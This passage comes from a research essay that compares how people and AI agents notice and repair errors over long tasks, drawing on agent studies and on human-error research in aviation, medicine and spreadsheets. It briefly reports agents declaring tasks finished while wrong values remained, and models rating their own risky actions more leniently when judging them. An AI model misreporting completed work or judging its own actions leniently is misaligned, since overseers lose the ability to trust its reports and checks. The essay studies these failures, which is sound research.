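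The same problem affects a larger study, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. Where every step was labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. Some of these errors follow from the first one, as in Wang and colleagues' lengthened tasks, where agents reused faulty tables and patched them locally instead of checking the original assumption. Others probably occur together because one part of the task is hard.

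In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating self-conditioning in an agent. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of ALFWorld tasks when it had no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record. The researchers then paused runs partway through and added failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. In other copies of the same runs, they added neutral text of the same length.

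Three failed actions lowered success by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the neutral text lowered it by almost 6. Across all the comparisons, the content of the errors lowered success by an extra 1.9 to 3.8 points. Self-conditioning therefore occurs in this setting, but its effect is much smaller than the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs. Some of the error-filled runs had more than three errors, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably arises because hard tasks lead to both errors and failure.

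A record of errors can also help, since an error message often shows what to do differently. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), models with 27 to 70 billion parameters made the right decision 57.8% of the time when they kept their real history and 45.6% when the researchers removed it. That result comes from only 19 messages, and smaller models showed no clear difference. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents which had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. Some types are easier to recover from than others, so this doesn't prove that agents learn from the first recovery, but strong self-conditioning would predict the opposite result.

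How much the record matters may also depend on the instructions. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models played a controller over 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or the real controller's replies in the context. On average, the real replies did not significantly improve the main measure of similarity to what the controller said next. Under one overly detailed prompt, however, the models that saw their own replies got steadily worse. One answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the aircraft over to the next facility, but it made the handover correctly when it had the real history.

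### Clearing the record

If old errors and long contexts both harm performance, a harness could help by removing text the agent no longer needs. Sinha and colleagues tried this by keeping only the most recent turns, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. It worked because the task was to keep a running total, and the latest total contains everything the model needs to compute the next one. But an agent writing software can't safely discard the record of its earlier work.

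Their other fixes helped less. Asking Gemma3 models to check the total before each turn helped early on, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from these checks, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Replacing the history with a summary looks more promising for longer work. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. After turn 20, GPT-4o-mini was right 65% of the time when it was given a verified summary of the current state instead of the conversation, compared with 9% when it was given the full history. Serval got a similar result by putting the correct number before each message. The model then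 returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

In both cases, someone outside the model made sure the summary was correct. An agent that summarises its own work can copy its mistakes into the summary. In the yen example, it might write "amounts are in cents" and leave out the dollar files that made this look true. An agent that started again from that note would still have the mistaken assumption, but not the files that led to it.

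In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's record leaves out an error that remains in its work. They paused agents that had just entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points. After a note that contained no information, 51% of the next few entries were correct, compared with 66% after a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value. When the researchers instead rewrote the record to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

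In a second experiment, the researchers paused agents in a set of simulated apps just after a change to a database. The researchers could undo the change, alter the record of it, or do both. The table shows how often the models then completed the task.

| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

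The models did better when the record was true, whether it reported a success or a failure. The comparison isn't perfect, because the failure message also stated that no data had changed, and in the grid experiment the models took over records that other models had written. But the results count against deleting errors just to stop a model from imitating them. Deleting a failed repair from the record may also leave the agent unaware that the repair left a special case in the tax function.

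The harness can't always detect errors either. In 393 of the 1,074 grid runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the system had confirmed as entered. A summary based only on those confirmations would repeat the error.

Chen and colleagues describe another approach, a system that gives each part of a task its own context so that an error in one part doesn't affect decisions in unrelated parts. This would protect the discount function from a messy repair of the tax function, but it wouldn't help if both functions rely on the mistaken assumption that amounts are in cents.

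### What people carry forward

After an hour of debugging, a programmer probably remembers that the tax function isn't the problem but not the exact text of every failed attempt. This memory works like a summary that the programmer keeps rewriting. The programmer also gets better with practice, as the board-game players studied by van Opheusden and colleagues did, whereas the models in Sinha and colleagues' task got worse at adding as the task went on.

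People do revise false beliefs during a task. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played games whose rules they had to discover. In 144 recordings, they accepted 15 false conclusions and later corrected 11 of them. One player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white endpoint was enough and took back the earlier explanation. But 15 cases is a small sample, and the games kept giving players evidence against their wrong ideas.

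People relying on memory can also be misled by their old mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect of wrong solutions on models to anchoring, in which information keeps influencing people's judgments even after they learn that it is wrong. Schoenfeld's students stuck to their first ideas even without a transcript of their work. None of these studies gave people and models the same history of errors, so the human advantage is plausible but unmeasured. A direct test would be to give programmers and agents the same half-finished script, with and without a log of failed repairs.

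### Whether agents need continual learning

Most agents can't change with practice the way people do, because the model's parameters stay fixed while it works. Whatever the model learns during a task exists only as text, and is lost if the harness removes that text. Continual learning would let a model update its parameters from its own experience. Proponents argue that an agent could then keep the lesson of an error without the whole record of the error.

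Experience on the job helps people. METR's contractors were much slower on its code than the people who maintained it, and an agent with fixed parameters and no notes is always in the contractors' position. Agents also lose lessons between tasks. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) repeatedly gave agents tasks they had already failed. Of the mistakes an ordinary agent repaired, it avoided only 52.4% on the second encounter and 42.9% through the third. When a method had the agent work out and keep a lesson from each repair, the figures rose to 76.9% and 67.3%.

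The reply is that text can do the same job as continual learning. Much of what a maintainer knows could be written in notes, and a model with a long context can read more of them in a minute than a person could in a day. Chen and colleagues describe systems that store each failure and its repair for use in later tasks. The length of tasks that models can complete has also kept growing so far, even though their parameters stay fixed after training.

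Another advantage of text is that people can read and correct it. If an agent wrongly writes "amounts are in cents", a colleague can delete it. If the agent learned the same rule by updating its parameters, the mistake would be harder to find and could affect other projects. Continual learning would also need some way to tell which experiences to learn from. An agent that had not yet seen an amount in yen could learn the wrong rule from an hour of apparently successful work.

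Notes work least well for knowledge that people can't put into words. The fire officer with the "sixth sense" could not have written down what was wrong with the burning house. If long projects depend on similar unspoken expectations about a particular codebase, agents may need to learn them by doing the work. An accurate page of notes could be enough if the projects depend mostly on facts, such as which currencies have no cents.

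## The view that people rely on colleagues, tools and breaks to recover

A programmer doesn't need to know which currencies have no cents if a colleague does. In an ordinary job, that colleague might read the script before anyone used it, a manager might ask for sample totals, and an automatic test might compare the results with last month's accounts. The programmer would also go home in the evening and look at the problem again in the morning.

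On this view, people get through long projects largely because they have colleagues, tools and breaks, and agents compare badly partly because researchers usually test them alone. The argument depends on people missing many of their own errors when they work alone, and on outside help finding a good share of those errors.

### How many of their own errors people find

In a 1984 experiment by Allwood, 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems and found 69% of their errors. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that they found 87% of the errors they made in carrying out a method, which are similar to slips, but only 52% of the errors they made in choosing one, which are mistakes.

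The difference came from sudden realisations, through which people caught 64% of the slips but only 23% of the mistakes. They caught similar shares of both (22% of slips and 26% of mistakes) by noticing an odd result and looking for the cause. Mistakes probably prompt fewer sudden realisations because the action matches the plan.

Rizzo and colleagues got a less clear result in 1987, when 16 people made 1,277 errors while using a database and found 1,097 of them. The researchers separated rule-based mistakes, in which a person applies a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, from knowledge-based mistakes, in which a person reasons wrongly about something unfamiliar. People missed slips and both kinds of mistake about equally often in one condition, but in the other they missed about a third of their knowledge-based mistakes and very few other errors.

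People also miss errors when they check someone else's work. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) had students check 44 spreadsheets that other students had built from a written description of a company. The checkers found 56% of the 97 errors.

| Errors | Slips missed | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors in statistics (Allwood) | 13% | 48% |
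| Own errors in a database, first condition (Rizzo and colleagues) | 16% | 14% rule-based, 18% knowledge-based |
| Own errors in a database, second condition (Rizzo and colleagues) | 5% | 6% rule-based, 32% knowledge-based |
| Other people's spreadsheet errors (Aurigemma and Panko) | 31% | 52% |

Slips are usually easier to find, but the database experiment shows that this depends on the task and the kind of mistake. The spreadsheets contained only 16 slips, so the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

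Errors in the overall design may be the hardest to find. Drawing on various spreadsheet studies, Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, roughly estimates that people find 85–99% of slips and 40–60% of wrong formulas, but almost none of the errors in the model as a whole, such as leaving out a cost. The rule about cents is partly an error of this last kind, because the programmer never considered that the currency might matter.

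Experience helps people find errors less than we might expect. Aurigemma and Panko describe a study by Anderson in which 65 people, with almost seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them. Of the participants, 42% missed the easiest error and 98% missed the hardest, a problem with dates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that people found 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and cites a study in which experienced users checked faster but found no more errors.

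Panko also reports that detailed inspections found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Even a low error rate can produce a figure this high. If a person leaves errors in 1% of formulas on average, a spreadsheet with 300 formulas has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The figure shows that people put faulty spreadsheets into use, but it gives little information about what share of their errors they had already fixed.

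### What remains for a colleague to find

Suppose a programmer makes 70 slips and 30 mistakes on a long project and finds them at the rates in Allwood's experiment. A colleague then reviews the work and finds errors at the rates in Aurigemma and Panko's.

| | Slips | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 70 | 30 |
| Left after the programmer's own checks | 9 | 14 |
| Left after the colleague's review | 3 | 7 |

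Mistakes make up 30% of the programmer's errors but about 60% of those left for the colleague. The review more than halves the number of remaining errors. If any unrepaired error would ruin the project, the programmer could manage a project about 2.3 times as long with the review as without it.

The example probably overstates how much the colleague helps, because the colleague has to find errors that someone else has already missed. If both of them have only worked with dollars, the colleague will miss the yen problem too.

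### Errors that other people catch

Studies of real work also find that people miss errors that others can see. Alexander describes a 1962 study by Barker in which an observer watched nine hospital nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors, including missed doses, wrong doses and drugs that nobody had ordered. The nurses noticed none of them. But the study counted errors in what patients received, so it would have missed any that a nurse corrected before giving the drug.

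*Behind Human Error* describes a 1987 review by Woods and colleagues of several studies of simulated and real nuclear plant emergencies. When operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that people need outside help to recover from mistakes. However, some of the benefit may come from having one more person look at the problem, rather than from that person's fresh point of view.

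For her own study, Alexander analysed 245 confidential reports of errors on commercial passenger flights. In the 224 reports where she could tell who had detected the error, air traffic controllers detected 53%, the person who made the error 24%, another member of the crew 19% and ground staff the rest. An earlier study of 371 reports of aircraft straying from their altitude also found that controllers detected about half.

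Pilots mostly file these reports when something has visibly gone wrong, so errors that they correct within seconds rarely appear. The reports therefore don't show that pilots miss three quarters of all their errors. Only 20% of the reported errors were slips, which Alexander takes as a sign that pilots catch most slips early. That is plausible, but the reports can't show how many slips the pilots made.

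Among errors serious enough to report, pilots were no more likely to detect their own slips than their own mistakes. They detected half of the 24 errors they made while reasoning about unfamiliar situations, compared with 19% of their errors in routine actions. Pilots may have had to find the reasoning errors themselves because a controller can see that an aircraft is at the wrong altitude but can't see that the pilot has misunderstood the autopilot.

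People seem to rely less on others to catch their mistakes in everyday life. When Sellen asked 75 people to record their errors throughout the day, someone else had to point out only 16% of the recorded errors. However, people can't record errors that nobody noticed.

### Staying with a failing plan

Pilots sometimes keep to a plan they should abandon because conditions have changed. Aviation researchers call this plan continuation error. For example, a pilot flying by sight may carry on toward the destination as clouds close in, then lose track of which way is up. Weather causes only about 4% of accidents in general aviation, which includes most private flying, but more than a quarter of the deaths. Pilots who continue into cloud account for only some of these deaths.

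A pilot in this position can see the clouds and notices the problem, but doesn't change the plan. The pilot has already put time and fuel into the flight, and turning back has a definite downside, while the danger of going on is uncertain. Schoenfeld's students had much less at stake, but they still kept computing an area for 20 minutes without knowing why.

People can also lack evidence against a plan because they didn't look for it. Alexander describes an experiment by van Eekhout in which 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. They made 86 errors. In 26% of these, they misidentified the fault, and in another 13% they formed a theory before they had finished checking the system's state. Once they had some evidence for their theory, they tended to carry on without looking for evidence against it.

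Doctors have similar problems. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, 25 interns treated simulated patients in 70 sessions. They settled on a diagnosis too early in 79% of the sessions, and in 76% they fixated on one early feature instead of considering the whole case. The researchers identified these errors by watching videos, so the percentages depend on their judgment of what counted as an error.

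A colleague who might break such a fixation can also cause one. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, participants who began with someone else's wrong diagnosis were easily misled by it. Those who recovered had no more experience or knowledge than those who didn't. The researchers recommend taking a systematic history and asking key questions. Similarly, an expert programmer might print the amount before tax instead of trusting a colleague's theory about the tax function.

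A misleading handover doesn't always do harm. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* tested medical officers in a simulated emergency during anaesthesia. The way a colleague framed the handover made no difference to how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis.

Groups can also make it harder to abandon a plan, because nobody wants to seem less committed than the rest. People in the American space programme call this "go fever", a term that dates from the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. They have since applied it to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead in cold weather despite a weak seal in one of its booster rockets.

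### Code inspection

Software companies have studied review more systematically than most organisations. In the usual method, which Fagan developed in the 1970s, a team of three to five people reads code line by line after its author explains what it should do. The team covers only about 100 statements in a session of up to two hours, because people find fewer errors when they hurry or work too long.

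Aurigemma and Panko report that one round of inspection done this way usually finds 60–80% of all errors. People inspecting code alone find fewer. Panko's 2008 review gives a range of 40–60%, but the 2016 review gives 20–40%.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 students look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The group meetings never revealed a new error, so the groups' advantage came only from combining what their members had already found.

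If each student had found each error with a 63% chance, independently of the others, three students together would have found 95%. The groups did worse, probably because people tend to overlook the same errors. For example, if each student had a 96% chance of finding each of the four easiest errors and a 30% chance of finding each of the other four, three students together would find 83%. Adding more people who think alike will soon stop helping, which is why Woods and colleagues' finding about a fresh point of view matters.

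Companies also inspect and test their code more than once. According to Aurigemma and Panko, programmers start with errors in 2–5% of lines, and only 0.1–0.2% of lines still have one when the software ships. Inspecting and testing thus remove 90–98% of the errors, far more than one person usually finds, but take 30–40% of development effort.

People make errors in spreadsheets about as often as in code, but they rarely test spreadsheets thoroughly, and the spreadsheets that organisations use contain almost as many errors as newly built ones. This suggests that organised review is a large part of why finished software has fewer errors. Another possible reason is that faulty code often crashes, while a faulty spreadsheet just gives a wrong number. Either way, people who build software learn of many errors through reviews, tests or crashes rather than by noticing them unaided.

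### Tests, tools and checklists

Tools are best at catching errors that leave a visible trace. Aurigemma and Panko tested two programs that flag suspicious cells in a spreadsheet, using the same 97 errors that the students had looked for. The programs usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. Most of the errors were mistakes in the plan itself, and a formula that correctly carries out a wrong plan has nothing unusual for a program to detect.

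Software tools did much better in a study by Powell, Baker and Lawson, who examined 50 spreadsheets from real businesses. The tools led them to about 80% of the errors they identified. But they spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet and did not ask the people who made it what it was for, so they may have missed many mistakes. That would make the tools look better than they were. The businesses' errors may also have been easier to flag than the students' errors.

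Reading code can reveal errors that tests miss. *Inspection catches 60% more errors than testing*, IfSQ's short summary of research from 1987, reports that inspection at a NASA software laboratory found 20–60% more errors than testing. If the programmer tested the order script only on dollar files, it would pass every time. But someone reading the line that divides by 100 could ask whether every currency has cents.

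Routine checks also help. Alexander could identify what alerted the crew to the error in 120 of the flight reports, and it was a routine check in 31% of these and an alarm in 13%. In Allwood's experiment, routine checks revealed only 2% of slips and 5% of mistakes. Airline procedures require pilots to make these checks, whereas Allwood's participants chose when to make them.

However, requiring a check doesn't ensure that people do it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared a drug in a simulated room that contained hazards and planted errors. They identified or avoided a median of six of the eight, but only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form. Their double checks should have covered seven items, but the median participant covered one.

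### Time away from the problem

People can also get a fresh view of a problem by leaving it and returning later, which psychologists call incubation. Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis of 117 studies, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found that people who took a break did better by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. That puts a typical person who took a break ahead of about 63% of those who didn't. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand.

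Some of the experiments found no benefit, and the size of the benefit depended on the task. Breaks helped most with tasks that require many different ideas, where the benefit was 0.65 standard deviations, and less with word and visual puzzles that depend on a single insight. Finding a false assumption in a script is probably more like solving one of these puzzles than listing new ideas, so a programmer may gain less from a break than the average benefit across the experiments.

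One explanation for the benefit is that people forget misleading ideas during a break. If so, a break works a little like giving an agent a new session with a summary of the facts. The person might remember which files had wrong totals but no longer be convinced that the tax function is to blame. These studies, though, measured whether people solved problems, not whether they corrected mistakes they had already built on. Someone who has spent a week writing code around the rule about cents might keep building on it after a weekend off.

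### What METR's tasks leave out

This view explains people's success on ordinary long projects better than it explains METR's data. The people who attempted METR's tasks had no colleagues to help them and generally had the same tools as the agents. If human success falls more slowly than agents' on these tasks, colleagues can't be the reason.

Breaks are a possible exception, because a person can take one without help. A baseliner who slept between two halves of an eight-hour task might return with a better idea. But a modest benefit on laboratory puzzles is weak evidence for a large difference between people and agents. Breaks would also flatten the human curve only if they helped more on longer tasks.

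METR's tasks include no regular feedback from a manager, and this omission matters more for projects that take months. METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets such feedback, or that it can do the whole job without any. We can't tell which from METR's tasks.

Human success on a month-long project usually includes the work of reviewers and testers, so comparing it with an agent working alone would exaggerate the difference between a person and an agent. Agents can have reviewers too, including other agents. A fairer and more informative comparison would give a programmer and an agent the same colleague, let both ask the same number of questions, and count the mistakes that remain.

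### Knowing when to ask

Those who think people detect their errors from within can reasonably reply that someone has to suspect they are wrong before they ask for help, and that this suspicion is itself metacognitive monitoring. If Ana and Ben could each ask a colleague about the orders they were unsure of, Ana would benefit more than Ben would, because her doubts are a better guide to her errors. When people recover with the help of colleagues, their own judgment may therefore be part of the reason.

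There is little direct evidence on how well people judge when to ask for help. Asking is also a skill. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* found that many of the errors junior doctors made in dealing with hospital systems occurred while they were trying to get help from a senior colleague. These doctors knew they needed help but went about getting it the wrong way, and they often misunderstood what a procedure was for.

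The reply also applies only to help that people ask for. Air traffic controllers detected most of the reported errors by pilots without being asked, and a code inspection includes the lines the author is sure about as well as the doubtful ones. Unrequested help matters most for confident mistakes. A programmer who is certain that amounts are in cents won't ask anyone about it, but a colleague who reviews every script will still read that line.

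## Whether agents fail to notice their errors or fail to repair them

An agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes and then repair them, and the explanations for poor recovery differ on which step fails more often. If agents lack an internal sense of error, most of their unrepaired errors should be ones they never noticed. If the main problem is poor planning or a misleading record, agents should often notice that something is wrong and then fail to fix it.

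### Correction without feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked language models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and the models often made it worse. Without that feedback, a model has to judge which of its answers are wrong before it can improve them.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it reviews all its answers, it fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones but changes 8 of the 80 right ones to wrong answers, so its score falls to 76. If a teacher first marks the wrong answers and the model reviews only those, its score rises to 84. The model fixes wrong answers equally well in both cases, but without the teacher it can't reliably distinguish them from right ones.

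The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it can spoil when it reviews its work. If a model is right 95% of the time, a review raises accuracy only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are much better than ordinary models at correcting themselves on problems with definite answers. They often write "wait" or "however" in their working and change course before answering. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted such words in the examples that developers use to train models. The typical example contained none in most collections written for ordinary models, but 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

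The improvement may not carry over to work without definite answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight leading models write scientific test questions under set rules, criticise them and revise them. On the first attempt the models produced about one valid question on average, and often none. Revising helped only modestly, and models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

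Newer models may do better at this task, but Chen and colleagues still treated unaided self-correction as unreliable in their July 2026 survey. Long projects include some work that a model can readily check, such as a total it can recalculate, and some that is harder to check, such as whether a plan covers everything the customer needs.

### The same error from two sources

A model that leaves an error alone may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer and not use it. To tell these apart, Tsui gave models the same error in two places. In one version of a very easy question, the model's own reply already states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model can continue writing. In the other, the user states that the answer is 3, and the model replies. The two versions are otherwise the same.

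Tsui then measured how often each model reached the right answer and calculated its "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

For example, a model that gets the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors planted in the solutions, and 448 problems with real errors made by language models.

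The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer when the error was in their own reply.

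| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

These models had the knowledge to fix most of the errors. But Tsui added "Wait" only where there was an error, so the word worked partly as a hint. An agent that stopped to reconsider after every step would also reconsider its right answers, and Huang and colleagues' result suggests it might make some of them wrong.

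The blind spot may also come more from the form of a conversation than from who made the error. A model that has already written a complete answer will most likely stop there, but it has to respond when a user states a wrong answer. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to separating failures to notice errors from failures to repair them. They asked models to judge whether actions in coding and tool use were correct or risky. The models missed more bad actions when an action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new context. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause the bias. The bias therefore seems to come more from where the action appears in the record than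 from models defending their own work.

Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The activity differed consistently between errors in the models' own replies and errors from users. When Tsui shifted it toward the pattern for users' errors, the models corrected more of their own errors. Random shifts of the same size mostly had no effect. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it probably works differently.

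Agents get a new turn each time a tool returns a result, which gives them more chances to reconsider than a model that has just finished a reply, but they still seem to have trouble catching their own errors. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 968 tool-use conversations with planted errors. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They were also much worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at diagnosing errors in other conversations.

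These comparisons are less controlled than Tsui's because users and assistants make different kinds of error, and repairing an error takes more than diagnosing it. Still, the results are consistent with Tsui's and come from a setting much closer to an agent's work.

### Errors that models really make

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, because the model may already know they are wrong. A model can reject a planted claim that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, but if it mistakenly believes that all amounts are in cents, it lacks the knowledge to notice the error.

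Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected. When the same models were shown these errors as if a user had made them, they corrected only 4.3–10.8%. This is a minimum estimate of the share they had the knowledge to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it and failed to use it whether the error was presented as their own or as a user's.

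The 64.5% and the 4.3–10.8% have different denominators. The first is a share of the planted errors that models could correct when they came from a user. The second is the share of all natural errors in the sample that models corrected once the source was changed, and its denominator includes errors they could not correct whatever the source. Showing an agent its own work as if someone else had done it doesn't give the agent any new knowledge.

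### Errors and repairs in 1,259 runs

*When to Intervene?* (Duan et al., October 2026) measured how often agents repair natural errors during longer work. It examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, and moved information between applications. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them without help.

One agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure airport field, and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the error at step 5 and took three more steps, until step 8, to reopen the airline's site and resume the search.

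Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks but 32.8% in the web tasks. The web runs all came from GPT-5 in a different harness, so the difference may not be due to the web tasks themselves. The web runs also lacked the original screenshots, which may have made some repairs impossible to confirm.

Duan and colleagues published the number of errors and repairs for each model, so readers can calculate how many errors each left unrepaired.

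| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 304 | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 339 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 343 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web) | 273 | 0.74 | 33% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrepaired errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made about half as many errors and left 34% of them unrepaired, compared with 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so making fewer errors contributed slightly more to the improvement than repairing a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run because it made fewer errors.

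The two Claude models probably differ in how well they recover. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%. But the agents didn't all recover on the same tasks. Of the tasks where at least one agent repaired all its errors, only one agent did so on 52.9%, and all three did on 7.8%. With one run per task, luck may explain part of this.

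These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the labels also involve judgment. Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first labelled the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every label and discussed the runs on which the two models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have made them more likely to accept an error the models had marked or overlook one that both models had missed. They also removed 90 desktop runs with incomplete or inconsistent labels, 56 of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

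### How quickly agents notice

When an agent visibly recognised an error that it later repaired, it usually recognised the error about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied more. In desktop tasks, 73.3% of these errors were repaired within two steps of being recognised, but some took far longer. The median time from error to repair was two steps in desktop tasks, where the longest case took 78, and three in web tasks, where the longest took 48.

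Duan and colleagues measured recognition time only for errors that agents later repaired, so these figures leave out errors that agents never noticed. If an agent noticed half its errors at once and never noticed the other half, its typical recognition time would still be one step. The figures therefore don't establish that agents notice errors quickly and struggle only with repairs.

Of the 1,403 errors, agents visibly recognised and repaired 553, repaired another 172 without showing that they had recognised them, and left 678 unrepaired. Duan and colleagues don't report how many of those 678 the agents noticed. The table shows what the results would mean if the agents noticed all of them or none.

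| | Agents noticed none of the 678 | Agents noticed all of the 678 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors visibly noticed | 39% | 88% |
| Share of those that agents repaired | 100% | 45% |

In the first case, the whole problem would be failing to notice errors, and in the second it would mostly be failing to repair them. The truth is presumably in between, since agents in other studies have failed in both ways. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents declared more than a third of their grids finished with a wrong value still in them. In METR's early tests, GPT-4 often repeated an action that had visibly failed.

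The 172 repairs without visible recognition are also ambiguous. In an example from Duan and colleagues, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it has already found that one product is too expensive and the other meets every requirement. It eventually picks the right product without mentioning the wasted steps. The agent may have noticed its error and not written about it, or it may have corrected the error without noticing, as people can and as the students in the eye-movement experiment did.

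### What unrepaired errors do to a task

Duan and colleagues studied 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none.

Runs in which agents repaired only some of their errors therefore succeeded no more often than runs in which they repaired none. We would expect this if one remaining error is often enough to ruin a task. However, a partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, so these runs may have involved harder tasks. And since agents still completed about a fifth of tasks without repairing anything, some errors must do little harm.

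An agent is more likely both to repair its errors and to finish when a task is easy for it, so the 60.0% doesn't mean that repair triples the chance of success. To measure the effect of repair itself, researchers would have to copy a run at the moment of an error, fix the error in one copy and let both continue.

Smaller models seem to recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on two sets of tool-use tasks, using GPT-5.6 Terra to judge which steps were wrong and whether the agent later fixed them. Qwen3-8B fixed 18.7% of its wrong steps overall. This figure isn't directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' because they counted repeated failures at the same thing as a single error.

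| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that were wrong | 16% | 29% |
| Wrong steps later fixed | 19% | 17% |
| Faulty runs with every error fixed | 18% | 3% |

The model fixed a similar share of wrong steps in both sets but rarely fixed all of them in a τ²-bench run, where it made more errors. If each repair independently has a 17% chance of success, an agent fixes everything in 17% of runs with one error but only 3% of runs with two. An agent can therefore fully recover much less often in a harder setting even when it repairs each error about as well as before.

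Li and Cai also found that after a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model made fewer errors but repaired them at about the same rate. Avoiding errors and recovering from them therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

### Confidence as a warning

An agent could catch more errors if it were less confident after wrong steps than after right ones. Developers can ask a model how sure it is or measure its confidence from inside, for instance from the probabilities it gives to its next words. Either measure is useful only if it separates right steps from wrong ones. Ana's confidence did this better than Ben's when they sorted the orders.

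Khullar and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about a model's stated judgments, which is that it may rate a step higher when the step appears in its own earlier turn. Suppose an agent rates each step out of 10 for correctness and rechecks anything below 6. A wrong step gets 5 when it comes from a user but 7 when it appears in the agent's own earlier turn, so the agent no longer rechecks it. If the ratings of right steps also rise by two points, from 8 to 10, developers can fix this by having the agent recheck anything below 8. If only the ratings of wrong steps rise, the ratings contain less information about which steps are wrong, and a new threshold can't restore it.

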